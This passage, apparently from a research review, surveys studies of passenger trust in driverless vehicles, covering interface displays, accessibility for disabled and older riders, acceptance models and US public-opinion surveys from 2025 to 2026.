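Trust also changes when the interface stays the same. Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, ran two pods at once through the Coventry warehouse, where partitions hid them from each other at the junctions. For 22 passengers the pods drove like a cautious human, slowing at each junction and creeping out as if to look. For 21 others the pods drove as if they were in radio contact. They went straight through a clear junction and stopped in good time when the other pod was coming, before passengers could see it. Everyone took four rides of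 about four minutes and filled in the twelve-statement questionnaire after each. The researchers analysed the scores of 41 people:

| Ride | Human-like style | Machine-like style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 69.4 |

Trust rose by an average of 7 points from the first ride to the last (margin of error 4.7 to 9.3), and it rose with both styles. Oliveira and colleagues had expected people to prefer the human-like pod, but the machine-like one scored higher on every ride, by nearly 4 points on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that an experiment of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting such a difference, so the two styles may well differ.

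The interviews show why people might disagree. One passenger thought the careful creeping inspired confidence because it was what people are used to. Another expected a vehicle with sensors on all sides to detect at once whether the way was clear, and found it odd that it had to edge out. Some did not know that vehicles could communicate with one another and could not understand why theirs had stopped for no apparent reason.

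Seven points is more than any display added in the other pod experiment, where trust with the best display was 5.6 points higher than before people had ridden. Part of that 5.6 must come from having ridden in a pod unharmed. The comparison with the plain display is more reliable, because the order of the displays varied and so experience did not favour any of them. The simulator study gives weaker evidence that experience raises trust. The group with no display gained almost 10 points (on the longer scale) from the first film to the last, but the scenes also changed, from a business park at 20 mph to a busy motorway, and everyone saw them in the same order.

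Riding may not fully explain the seven-point rise in the pods either. No group filled in the questionnaire four times without riding, and people may grow more generous, or more careless, each time they see the same twelve statements. The rides were also uneventful. Among Wang and colleagues' first-time riders on real streets in Guangzhou, trust more commonly fluctuated than rose steadily.

How long the effect of a display lasts is still unknown. Everyone in the pod and simulator experiments took part in a single session and spent 15 to 20 minutes riding or watching. Several passengers in the display experiment said that they would stop needing the information once they got used to the pod. If so, a good display might make trust grow faster without changing the level it eventually reaches, which would still help a company that has to persuade people to take a second ride. To find out, researchers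 would have to show the displays to the same people for weeks, then remove the displays for some of them.

### More trust than the car deserves

The vehicles in both pod experiments only appeared to detect their surroundings. They followed fixed routes, and their displays of detected people were recorded animations that software timed to the pod's position. An orange rectangle appeared around a cardboard figure because the researchers knew where they had put it. Simulating detection is a legitimate way to test a design before the technology exists, but trust still increased in these experiments, which shows that a display can increase trust even when it has no connection to how well the vehicle detects people.

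Such a display is most dangerous in a car that the driver must supervise. A driver who sees every cyclist outlined on a screen may conclude that the car has the street under control and look down at a phone, and the car may then miss the next cyclist. In *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, researchers showed people videos of a driver-assistance system explaining itself in more or less detail. More detailed explanations generally led to higher confidence in the system, as measured by questionnaires. Whether that confidence is beneficial depends on how drivers act on it.

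An experiment can tell persuasion from calibration only if it varies how reliable the car is. Suppose that people rate their trust from 1 to 7 after riding in a reliable car and an unreliable one, with three different interfaces. The numbers are invented:

| Interface | Reliable car | Unreliable car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive display | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
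| Informative display | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The persuasive display raises trust by one point in both the good car and the bad car. With the informative display, people trust the good car more and the bad car less. Its average trust score across the two cars is 4.25, the same as with no display, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would call it useless and choose the persuasive one. Nearly all the experiments above used a single well-behaved vehicle, so they can't be used to tell an informative display from a persuasive one.

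*When more is less* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people used a car that drives itself but may ask them to take over. The in-car agent gave each group a low, medium or high amount of information, and every participant experienced both a reliable and an unreliable version of the agent.

Ma and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which the interface showed the automation's limits. Drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain reacted faster and more safely when it failed. In one experiment, these drivers were also more likely to turn to other tasks. Together, these results suggest that drivers calibrated their trust, relaxing when uncertainty was low and becoming more attentive when it was high. Ma and colleagues also cite work that supports teaching people in advance what a system can and cannot do.

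A robotaxi designer can't simply copy the uncertainty symbol, because passengers can't take the wheel. The rider who read "sensor lost" on her dashboard received honest information about reliability, but she could do nothing about it but worry. For passengers, a message meant to calibrate trust probably has to include something they can do, such as staying seated until a remote operator calls or checking for bicycles before opening the door.

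Experiments can show whether people rely on a vehicle only when something could go wrong, and researchers take care to prevent that. The pods were slow and had an emergency-stop button inside. Ma and colleagues left near-misses and bad weather out of their films because these might strongly affect people's views of AVs. Such precautions are sensible with volunteers, but they mean that a score of 66 out of 84 in a warehouse applies to a ride with hardly any risk.

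### Where the displays came from

Oliveira and colleagues say a multidisciplinary team developed the pod displays. Their experiment, like the others on displays, explanations and buttons, tested the interfaces rather than the method used to design them. The experiment on crowdsourced signals for pedestrians came closer to testing the method, but the researchers did not measure trust.

Ma and colleagues had the material for a small test of the method but did not run one. Before the experiment, they asked six people, one at a time, to match their icons with phrases and with scenes from the films. Some icons confused people, so the researchers reworded some displays, coloured the road to show the direction of traffic, and replaced a clock, meant to show that the car was waiting for a clear route, with a red traffic-jam sign. Six new people then matched everything correctly. The twelve interviews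 took about 15 minutes each, or roughly three hours in total.

The interviews served their purpose of making the icons easier to understand, but the study did not show whether the icons also became easier to trust. Ma and colleagues could have tested this by giving a fourth group of ten the original icons, including the clock.

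## Studies with disabled and older passengers

The displays that raised trust in the pod and simulator experiments were all visual, so a blind passenger would have gained nothing from them. An interface can score well with people who can use it and still prevent others from travelling.

The US Department of Transportation's Complete Trip initiative covers travel from planning a journey to arriving. In *The Autonomous Vehicle Assistant (AVA)*, Fink, Doore and colleagues (2023) explain its core idea, that a passenger who gets stuck at any stage cannot make the trip. If a trip has seven steps and each one independently stops one passenger in ten, only about 48% of passengers will arrive (0.9⁷).

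Different steps stop different people:

| Step | Who may be stopped | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request a car | Blind people, people with cognitive disabilities | A screen reader cannot read the app, or the app asks too much at once |
| Find it | Blind and low-vision people, slow walkers | A parked electric car is silent, and may leave after a short wait |
| Board | Wheelchair users, blind people, people with weak hands | There is no ramp, or the handle lies flush with the door |
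| Secure | Wheelchair users, people who cannot fasten a belt | Nobody is there to do up the straps |
| Follow the ride | Blind people, deaf people | The reason for a stop appears only on a screen, or comes only by voice |
| Get out | Blind people, wheelchair users | The passenger cannot see a cyclist coming, or a parked car blocks the ramp |
| Reach the door | Blind people, people with dementia | Nobody points out the right building |

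### Finding the car

Taxi and rideshare drivers now deal with many of these problems. *Fully Autonomous Vehicles for People with Visual Impairment* (Fink, Holz and Giudice, 2021) summarises interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people who used services such as Uber. Many said that finding the car was the hardest part, even when they could talk to the driver. Drivers also chose convenient places to stop and described the surroundings, though not all of them were helpful. In another study, some drivers admitted that they did not want passengers with guide dogs, a problem that driverless vehicles should remove.

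From 2020 to 2022 the Department of Transportation ran the Inclusive Design Challenge, a competition with $5 million in prizes for making AVs usable by disabled people. Fifty teams from universities and companies entered designs that addressed cognitive, physical and sensory barriers. Ten teams won a prize in the first round, and three of those won again in the second.

One of the three winners was AVA, a phone app for blind and low-vision travellers from a team led by the University of Maine. The team first interviewed 12 people with impaired vision about their problems and possible solutions. The app gives directions to the door such as "15 feet at 2 o'clock", which one interviewee proposed, and has a button to make the car honk, which another wanted.

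Ordinary phone positioning is often wrong by five metres or more, so AVA adds a short-range radio sensor accurate to about ten centimetres. The app speaks directions, and the phone vibrates more strongly as the user approaches the door handle.

To test the sensor, the team blindfolded ten sighted students and placed them 20 feet behind a parked car. With ordinary positioning, none found the door handle, and the phone's estimates of the 20-foot starting distance ranged from 6 to 72 feet. With the radio sensor, nine found the handle, in 49 seconds on average. Six blind and low-vision people then tried the whole app with their own canes or guide dogs. All six avoided a traffic cone on the path and reached the handle.

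The usual objections to blindfolds matter less here, because the students were testing whether the phone pointed at the car, and a gap between none and nine out of ten is hard to attribute to the blindfold. The students' times are a poor guide to how fast a cane user would be. The six later testers had all taken part in the interviews, so some were judging features they had asked for. The app's camera missed a quarter of the overhanging branches in its test photographs, and a cane does not detect branches at head height either.

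Testers wanted these features inside Uber or Lyft instead of in another app. In 2023, AVA was still a prototype that needed trials on ordinary streets. The Maine laboratory went on to study other steps of the trip.

The competition did not test human-centred design, because it encouraged every team to involve users throughout and so had no comparison group. It could have done so, since dozens of teams worked to the same brief.

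AVA's guidance starts once the car has arrived. While waiting, sighted passengers can watch the car on a map and see it stop around the corner, but blind passengers usually hear only a time and perhaps a distance. In *Accessible Maps for the Future of Inclusive Ridesharing*, Fink, Milne and colleagues (2024) built a map that passengers can feel. The phone vibrates when a finger touches a road, vibrates more strongly on the car's route, and pulses at the car. A voice names whatever the finger is touching.

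Twelve blind and low-vision people each followed three simulated pick-ups with the map and three with only the spoken time and distance. In each set, one car arrived as promised, one was 30 seconds late, and one stopped at a different corner. Participants were more confident of finding and reaching the car with the map (4.03 out of 5, against 3.53 without it). Their confidence in the arrival time and their sense of understanding the car's behaviour hardly changed.

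The p-value for the first difference was 0.021. A strict correction for testing three questions would require a value below about 0.017, so the gain is promising but uncertain. Participants missed the changed pick-up point on four of 12 rides with the map, as often as without it.

Their comments while waiting are more persuasive. With the map, 81% of the comments the researchers classified were inferences, for example that the car had stopped at a light. Without the map, 26% were inferences, and people mostly repeated the time or distance. Participants did not have to walk to a car. Afterwards, one of the researchers, who is blind, used a version with the street names participants had asked for and correctly traced the shortest walking route to the car all three times.

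The 16 blind and low-vision people in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* commented on what robotaxis already do. One objected to cars that honk to identify themselves, because he had only just worked out the direction by the second honk, when the sound stopped. He wanted a continuous sound. *Dude, Where's My (Autonomous) Car?* (Fink, Brown and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12. At pickup, they most wanted to know the car's make and model and how to find the right one. They preferred to hear information through their own phones.

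### Getting in and finding a seat

Participants in *Designing for Dignity* were 56 years old on average, and seven were totally blind. They travelled around Brisbane, Australia, in a people carrier in groups of two or three. The human driver stayed silent to imitate an AV, although participants knew he was there. Several warned about features that sighted people find convenient. A door that opens by itself might hit a blind passenger, or the passenger might walk into it, and flush door handles cannot be found by touch.

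In video recordings, participants ran their hands over doors, handles and empty seats before settling in. Touch was already part of how they used a car, which matters for the design of the rest of the cabin.

*Get In Touch with Your Seat* (Fink, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested whether touch could help people find a free seat in a driverless shuttle. Eight legally blind people entered a mock-up cabin with six seats in a semicircle. In one condition, a phone described where the seat was. In the other, it also showed a vibrating map of the cabin, and chimes sounded from the entrance and the seat.

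All eight participants found the right seat with the map and chimes, in 18 seconds on average. With speech alone, four sat on the wrong side of the cabin, and the average time was 52 seconds. The time difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The difference in accuracy is less certain because it rests on four people. If the two versions were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same version one time in eight. It is also unclear whether the map was needed, since the chimes might have been enough on their own. Seven of the eight preferred having both. One participant wanted to be able to switch each source of information on and off.

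### Following the ride

Blind participants in the Brisbane groups said they put their lives in other people's hands every day, and some called it "blind faith". A high trust score from such a passenger may therefore be weak evidence of the interface's quality. The researchers suspect this trust is more fragile without a driver, because passengers can blame a bad taxi ride on the individual driver but may blame a driverless car's unexplained braking on all driverless cars.

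After a sudden stop, participants wanted to be able to ask what had happened, but they did not want a running commentary. One man imagined a voice telling him there was a bicycle at six o'clock and said it would be "almost like it's mocking me", since he could not see the bicycle or do anything about it. Others liked the idea of a "tourist mode" that described the surroundings on request.

After the ride, the researchers handed round objects that represented different kinds of touch signal, including a coin-sized vibrator, a heat pad, Play-Doh and a rubber band. Most participants still preferred voice, because they had practised listening for years and would have had to memorise a new code of vibrations.

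Meinhardt, Rück and colleagues, in *Hey, What's Going On?*, had four blind and low-vision people aged 43 to 66 design a touch interface at Ulm University in Germany. The participants ranked the information they would want during a ride, putting where things are at the destination first, followed by the time or distance remaining and the reasons for delays and stops. Working in pairs, they then arranged 3D-printed shapes on a wooden board covered with Velcro.

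The researchers used the results to design OnBoard, a panel with parts that rise and move to show what the car is doing, and an audio interface that works with one button. Fourteen people, averaging 60 years old, tried both on a moving chair in front of a large screen. Ratings of trust, perceived safety and usability were similar for the two interfaces. OnBoard took more mental effort, and only five people preferred it. Several disliked searching the panel for the right part, while others liked being able to pick out one piece of information without listening to the rest. The researchers ran no significance tests because the group was small and its members' sight varied greatly, so the differences may be due to chance.

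### Getting out and reaching the door

The same laboratory had more success with touch at the end of the trip. In *Light My Way* (Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues, 2025), five blind and low-vision people said they currently rely on others, such as taxi drivers, when they get out of a vehicle. They then tried rough prototypes of a phone that named whatever the user pointed it at, a car window that named whatever a finger touched, and a panel of bars that rose where there were obstacles. Four of the five disliked the phone, because people getting out with a cane need their hands. Participants liked the panel for a quick overview, but wanted a voice to warn them about cyclists.

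The team combined these preferences in PathFinder, a panel beside the car door. A pointer shows the direction of the destination. Each of five buttons represents part of the area outside the door and rises if there is an obstacle there. Pressing a button gives a spoken description, and the car announces cyclists and pedestrians automatically.

Sixteen people then compared PathFinder with an interface that gave equivalent information by voice only. They sat beside a real car door in front of three screens, which showed a city street or a country road:

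| Measure | PathFinder | Voice only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (20-point scale, lower is better) | 7.75 | 11.09 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| Awareness of the surroundings (−20 to 40) | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| Feeling of safety, city (−3 to 3) | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Feeling of safety, country (−3 to 3) | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Time until ready to get out | 1 min 46 s | 1 min 57 s |

PathFinder reduced mental demand (p = 0.005) but did not significantly improve usability or awareness. With voice only, participants felt less safe in the city than in the country, while with PathFinder the setting made almost no difference. This pattern was statistically significant, though the drop with voice was only about a third of a point. The researchers did not measure trust. Participants never opened the door, so the study can't show whether anyone would have stepped out in front of a bicycle.

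The contrast with OnBoard makes sense if touch works well for conveying where things are and speech for conveying what has just happened. One Brisbane participant had already suggested something similar. She saw little use for a tactile map while the car was moving, but would have liked one when it was parking, so that she could feel that the right house was three along.

Designers have done less to help passengers cover the last few metres to their destination. PathFinder gives the direction and distance but does not guide passengers there. In the workshop, people had said that once outside they would manage with a cane or a guide dog. In the later test, one person complained that the information stopped a few metres from the car. Another blind passenger, in Brisbane, wanted to know whether the car had stopped on the driveway, across it, or at the path to the front door. The car could announce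 this in one sentence if its map were good enough.

### Building prototypes or judging them

OnBoard and PathFinder came from similar workshops in which participants did different tasks. *Rethinking Accessible Prototyping Methods for Blind and Visually Impaired Passengers* (Meinhardt and Rukzio, 2025) compares the results. The four people who built their own panels from printed shapes got deeply involved in the task, but they used only the shapes provided and may never have considered anything those shapes could not represent. The five people who tried ready-made prototypes could feel what each one did, so they gave much more detailed criticism, though they had fewer chances to propose something completely different.

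Meinhardt and Rukzio recommend combining the two approaches by giving people a basic working prototype and then letting them change it on the spot with clay or printed parts. This takes several sessions, which is hard on participants who find travelling difficult. They also ask researchers to publish their building plans and describe what failed, because teams tend to abandon a prototype after one study and others then run into the same problems.

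This advice comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. The workshops had different people and topics, and following a ride may be harder to design for than getting out of a car. The ready-made prototypes may also have restricted people less than the comparison suggests, since participants in that workshop had 45 minutes of open discussion before they touched them.

The experiments compared touch with sound. OnBoard was tested against an audio interface from the same workshop, and PathFinder against one modelled on an earlier research system. The experiments don't show how a panel designed without blind people would have performed, so they don't test human-centred design.

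### Simulated impairments

*Evaluating Multimodal Interfaces for Visually Impaired Users in Autonomous Ridesharing* (Xu, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that sound can close the gap in trust between "visually impaired" and sighted users. The experiment compared three groups of eight people using a simulated robotaxi interface. "Visually impaired" users who had both a screen and a voice rated their trust and satisfaction about as highly as sighted users did. Those without the voice were less confident about finding their way and identifying the right car.

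The "visually impaired" users had normal sight, and the 24 participants were about 28 years old on average. Software blurred the screen to imitate low vision, but everything else in the room stayed sharp. As in the blindfold exercises, the participants lacked the skills that disabled people develop over years.

The claim that the groups were comparable would be weak even if the participants had been blind. With eight people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about one and a half standard deviations. Smaller differences in trust could easily have been missed. The remaining finding is that people who can't read a screen do better when the information is also spoken. Xu and colleagues call for tests on real roads with people who have impaired vision.

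### Wheelchair users, deaf people and people with cognitive disabilities

Wheelchair users face mainly physical barriers. They need a ramp or lift, enough clear kerb space to use it, and room to turn inside the vehicle. On many buses, the driver straps the chair to the floor. Knightley and Avis judged that technology could not yet replace a person who helps a passenger on crutches into a seat, and fastening a wheelchair raises similar difficulties.

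For wheelchair users, the app has to record the size of the chair so that the right vehicle comes, and the car has to choose a kerb with room for the ramp. If a machine fastens the chair, the passenger needs a signal that it has locked, because someone who can't turn round can't check the straps behind them. Kuck and colleagues, who study driverless shuttles, similarly say that disabled passengers in general face barriers from missing information as well as from the shuttle itself.

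A deaf passenger can read a screen but misses anything that comes only by voice. This is most serious in an emergency, if the only way to reach a person is a voice call. Text chat would help, as would video for people who use sign language. Vibration could also help, but *Designing for Dignity* reports that when Ranjbar and colleagues tried vibrating signals for blind AV passengers, memorising the patterns took considerable effort. Deafblind passengers can use neither a screen nor a voice, and one of the Brisbane participants mentioned them as a reason not to rely on speech alone.

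People with cognitive disabilities may manage an ordinary trip but get stuck when something changes. A passenger who has learned to get out at the library may not know what to do if the car stops 200 metres away because of roadworks. Short messages that use the same words every time should help, and an automatic message to a relative or support worker might too. Researchers have to include unexpected changes in their tests, because this problem would not appear on a trip that goes to plan.

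These are design arguments rather than results. The measured comparisons in this section all concern impaired vision, so they do not show whether a locking signal reassures a wheelchair user or whether text chat is quick enough for a frightened deaf passenger. The evidence is limited even for blind people, because the experiments had between 6 and 16 participants with impaired vision, who usually came for a single session, and none took place in a working robotaxi.

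### Older passengers

Many older people would not call themselves disabled but see, hear and walk less well than they used to. The AVA team surveyed 90 volunteer drivers for ITNAmerica, a non-profit transport service whose members are 80 years old on average. About two thirds agreed that reaching the car and avoiding obstacles on the way could be hard for their passengers. Only a third said the same about finding the door handle, which was the main target in AVA's tests. Fink and colleagues suggest this is because many passengers still have some useful sight.

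According to Fink and colleagues, 90 to 95% of legally blind people have some sight, yet designers of navigation aids often plan only for total blindness. AVA therefore also draws bright, high-contrast frames around obstacles on the phone's screen. These frames may be enough to keep someone with failing sight from tripping over a cone.

In *Design Needs and Perceptions of Older Adults Regarding Shared-Use Automated Vehicles*, Lam, O'Rourke and colleagues (2023) let 12 older and 10 younger adults examine a parked driverless shuttle with added accessibility features. They argue that hands-on exploration gives older people a more accurate idea of what a vehicle can and cannot do than questionnaires about imaginary vehicles. Their conference abstract gives no results. The older group averaged 66, much younger than ITNAmerica's members. Because the shuttle was parked, the study couldn't test whether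 people with poor balance would stay upright when it braked.

### How accessibility testing differs

Accessibility testers have to seek out people with rare needs rather than recruit whoever answers an advert, as an ordinary usability test can. The Brisbane team recruited through organisations for blind people and asked disability advocates to check that the sign-up forms worked with assistive technology. Participants could bring a guide dog or a support worker. The Ulm researchers offered help with transport.

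Participants in the Brisbane study had to be able to reach the university, which the researchers acknowledge favoured people who travel with some independence. Fink and colleagues cite a 1986 estimate that 30% of blind and visually impaired people never leave home alone. These people might gain the most from driverless cars but are the least likely to take part in a laboratory study.

Suitable participants are hard to find, so the same people tend to take part in more than one stage of a project. All five members of the PathFinder workshop were among the 16 people who later tested PathFinder. Returning participants can tell designers whether a problem they raised has been fixed, but they can't show how a newcomer would cope. A cautious team would report results for returning and new participants separately.

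The prototypes also have to be different. A blind tester cannot use a paper sketch and needs something to touch or hear from the first day. Cheap stand-ins such as Velcro boards keep the cost down, but people may judge the stand-in rather than the idea. In Brisbane, one man said of the heat pad that "something's on fire", but he may have been reacting to the pad itself rather than to the idea of gentle warmth in an armrest.

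Some standard methods also work badly. Fink and colleagues note in their map study that thinking aloud is awkward while listening to a talking interface. Researchers often read questionnaires aloud to blind participants, who then have to give their ratings to someone who may have built the device. This probably makes low scores rarer. Having an outsider collect the ratings, or letting people answer on their own phones, would reduce the problem.

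Averages are also less useful in these studies because passengers' needs conflict. One man in the PathFinder workshop, who had 5% of normal vision, disliked getting too much information, while a woman with 1% wanted more. An amount halfway between might suit neither. She proposed letting passengers adjust the amount, and AVA does this through a profile that sets the app's text size, speech and level of detail. However, passengers have to disclose a disability in the profile, and blind people who have had drivers refuse their guide dogs may hesitate to do so. Settings also can't resolve physical conflicts. For example, wheelchair users need a flat kerb, but blind people use a raised kerb to tell where the pavement ends.

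Some people cannot enter the test vehicle at all, and reports can easily omit them. Suppose a team invites ten people to try a pod, and two can't board because their wheelchairs don't fit through the door. The other eight ride and rate it 6 out of 7 on average. The pod would look excellent if the team reported only that rating. The team should first report that eight of the ten people completed the trip, which makes the door the first thing to fix. It should also test the screen with the two wheelchair users in a mock-up cabin with a wider door, so that they have a say in the rest of the design.

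### Do features for disabled riders help everyone?

Supporters of accessible design often say it benefits all users. The usual example is the dropped kerb, which wheelchair users need and people with pushchairs or suitcases also like. Fink and colleagues make this case for AVA, arguing that most people, whatever their sight, have trouble finding their car at an airport or in a busy car park.

The argument is plausible, but the AVA study did not test it. The sighted students wore blindfolds, so the results don't show whether a sighted traveller at an airport would find the car faster with the app than with a number plate and a map. An inexpensive test would be to compare how quickly sighted people find a car in a full car park with and without the app.

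The claim that accessible design helps all passengers is strongest for information. Blind passengers in Brisbane wanted to know why the car had braked, and so did the sighted riders Deng and He interviewed. A spoken explanation on request would serve both groups, as well as anyone reading a book. The claim is weaker for signals that affect other people. A car that makes a continuous sound until its passenger finds it would be a nuisance outside a block of flats at night. Features that are convenient for the majority also do not automatically help disabled people, as doors that open by themselves show.

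Relying on the claim that accessibility helps everyone also carries a risk. If a company pays for accessibility only on those grounds, it has a reason to build spoken explanations but not the equipment that holds a wheelchair in place, because that equipment doesn't help other passengers. Wheelchair users can't travel safely without it, however few of them book rides.

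## Surveys of acceptance

Laboratory tests with disabled passengers involve small groups of people who can get to the laboratory. Surveys reach many more people, including some who have never seen a robotaxi and some who could not get into one. But their answers are self-reported and often about a ride they have never taken.

Most acceptance surveys measure stated intention. A typical item might be "I would use a robotaxi if one were available where I live", which people rate from 1 to 7. Other questions cover beliefs that might explain the answer, and researchers use a model to relate these beliefs to intention.

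### The models behind the questions

Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model in the 1980s to predict whether office workers would use new software. The model explains people's intention to use a technology by two beliefs, that it would help them do what they want to do (perceived usefulness) and that it would take little effort (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also contributes to usefulness, because people get less done with a program they struggle to use.

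In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged this model with several rivals. They added social influence (whether people who matter to you think you should use the technology) and practical support. A later version for consumers added enjoyment, value for money and habit. The Chinese study that Deng and He summarise uses these terms. Researchers who study AVs usually add trust, because passengers risk more than users of office software do.

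A simple version of the model has two equations:

usefulness = *a* × ease + error

intention = *b* × usefulness + *c* × ease + *d* × trust + error

Researchers average each person's answers into a score for each belief, express the scores in standard deviations, and estimate the weights that fit best. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. People who find robotaxis one standard deviation easier to use than average will then, on average, state an intention 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Of that, 0.1 comes directly from ease and 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) through usefulness.

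The weights in these models describe how people differ from one another at one moment, not what happens to a person when the app changes. A designer therefore can't conclude from them that a better app would make the service easier to use and lead more people to ride. The researchers also chose which way the arrows point, and a model with some arrows reversed often fits the same answers equally well. For example, people who have already decided to ride because it is cheap may tell themselves that it is easy and safe.

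### Why trust and intention go together

JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* reported that 77% of robotaxi riders in its 2024 survey would choose a robotaxi over a service such as Uber if the price were the same. Of the same riders, 76% were confident in self-driving vehicles. Since trust and intention to ride were both high in this group, a company might conclude that raising trust would win it more customers.

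An interest in new technology would explain riders' trust in robotaxis and their intention to use them as well as the interface would. JD Power described riders in its 2023 survey as "new-tech adopters", who may trust robotaxis and want to ride in them whatever the screen shows. Good driving could also raise both trust and intention. Riders in the 2024 survey rated the experience 8.53 out of 10 on average, and JD Power named vehicle technology, which covers far more than the interface, as the biggest contributor.

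Even if trust increases intention, the survey did not compare two interfaces, so it cannot show that a better one would increase trust. The gain in intention might also be small. In the pooled experiments on human-like features, voices and other sounds raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations. If the weight *d* were 0.4 and entirely causal, such a sound would raise intention by 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations, moving an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

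Attitude and intention can also move in opposite directions. *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), by the polling company YouGov, reported that Americans' impression of Waymo, a robotaxi company, had declined while their consideration of it had increased, possibly because Waymo was opening in more cities and more people had a practical reason to think about using it.

### What Americans said in 2026

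Several national surveys covered driverless cars between October 2025 and May 2026. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) reported Gallup's results, and *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reported those of the Pew Research Center. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) analysed a university survey. The other two surveys are JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

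| Survey | People asked | Have ridden | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| James (Gallup), October 2025 | US adults | 10% | 19% would own or lease a driverless car |
| Bishop (Pew), February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 5% | 23% at least somewhat comfortable riding |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | 7% | 25% comfortable riding alone |
| JD Power, April 2026 | 2,898 vehicle owners | not given | fewer than 25% comfortable riding |
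| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | 4% | 32% would want to ride |

The surveys agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Pew found that 7% of people would be "extremely or very" comfortable and another 16% would be somewhat comfortable. The total of 23% is close to the figures from JD Power and the university survey.

Survey results differ more on how many people have ridden in an autonomous vehicle. Gallup asked first and got the highest figure, so the spread of robotaxis cannot explain the difference. Some respondents may be counting rides in cars that a driver supervises. JD Power found that only 58% of consumers correctly identified full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024.

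Confidence in autonomous vehicles has not improved, although understanding of them has. JD Power's index, which combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and willingness to buy one, was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Gallup found that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Over the same period, the share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%.

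Many people are afraid to ride in driverless cars. In the YouGov survey, 61% would feel unsafe as a passenger, and 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, against 7% who chose the driverless car. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reported on a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025, in which six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier. The sample was 888 adults, according to the car-buying guide Kelley Blue Book, so chance alone could produce almost all of the four-point rise. In YouGov's November 2026 comparison, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

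An interface could address only some of the objections to driverless taxis. When YouGov asked about their disadvantages, 49% of respondents chose the lack of human assistance and 36% the limited ability to adjust the route. A good help button and a screen for changing the destination might reassure these people. But 59% chose job losses for human drivers, which an interface cannot prevent, and 59% chose technical malfunctions, which a display can make less frightening but not less frequent.

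Trust also depends on what the car is used for. In JD Power's survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in a self-driving vehicle for picking up food, and 31% for transporting children. A general question about trust would not show this difference.

### Riders and everybody else

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders. In the university survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would be comfortable riding alone. Batur and Pendyala found that riding experience was more strongly linked to comfort than any other characteristic.

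Riding probably does not explain all of the difference in comfort between riders and non-riders, because riders chose to ride and differ from other respondents. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college education or an associate degree. It was 10.2% among men and 4.1% among women. Younger, better-educated and male respondents were also more comfortable with AVs in general.

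Choice alone could in principle produce the whole gap. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 250 are comfortable with the idea of riding alone and 750 are not, and suppose that a ride never changes anyone's mind. One in five of the comfortable people takes a ride, but only 20 of the others do:

| | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Do not ride | 200 | 730 | 22% |
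| Everyone | 250 | 750 | 25% |

In this invented example, riding has no effect on comfort, yet the numbers almost exactly match the survey, in which 7% of respondents had ridden and 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable. The match requires comfortable people to be seven or eight times as likely to ride as others. That is a large difference, but adults aged 25 to 44 were more than eleven times as likely to have ridden as those over 65.

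Riding in an autonomous vehicle probably increases trust, but many riders already trust the vehicle before they ride. ITS Digest reported that in JD Power's 2023 survey, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride, while 51% said their trust was already high and stayed that way. Riders may misremember how they felt beforehand, but the answers suggest that about half were confident before they got in. The Coventry pod study gives better evidence that riding increases trust, because its researchers followed the same passengers over four rides and found that their trust rose.

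Confidence also varies by location. In 2024, 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident, compared with 20% of non-riders generally. Comparing riders only with non-riders in these cities therefore narrows the gap from 56 points to 42. JD Power attributes the higher confidence in these cities to people seeing the cars around, but companies may also have launched in cities whose residents already liked new technology. The same doubt applies to a poll reported by InsideEVs, a news site on electric cars, in which about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, against 12% elsewhere.

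Most people with a driverless taxi service nearby have not tried it. In the YouGov survey, 19% of respondents knew of driverless taxis in their own city or town, but only 3% had ridden in one there, or about one in six of those who knew. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, a poll of 1,280 residents found that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

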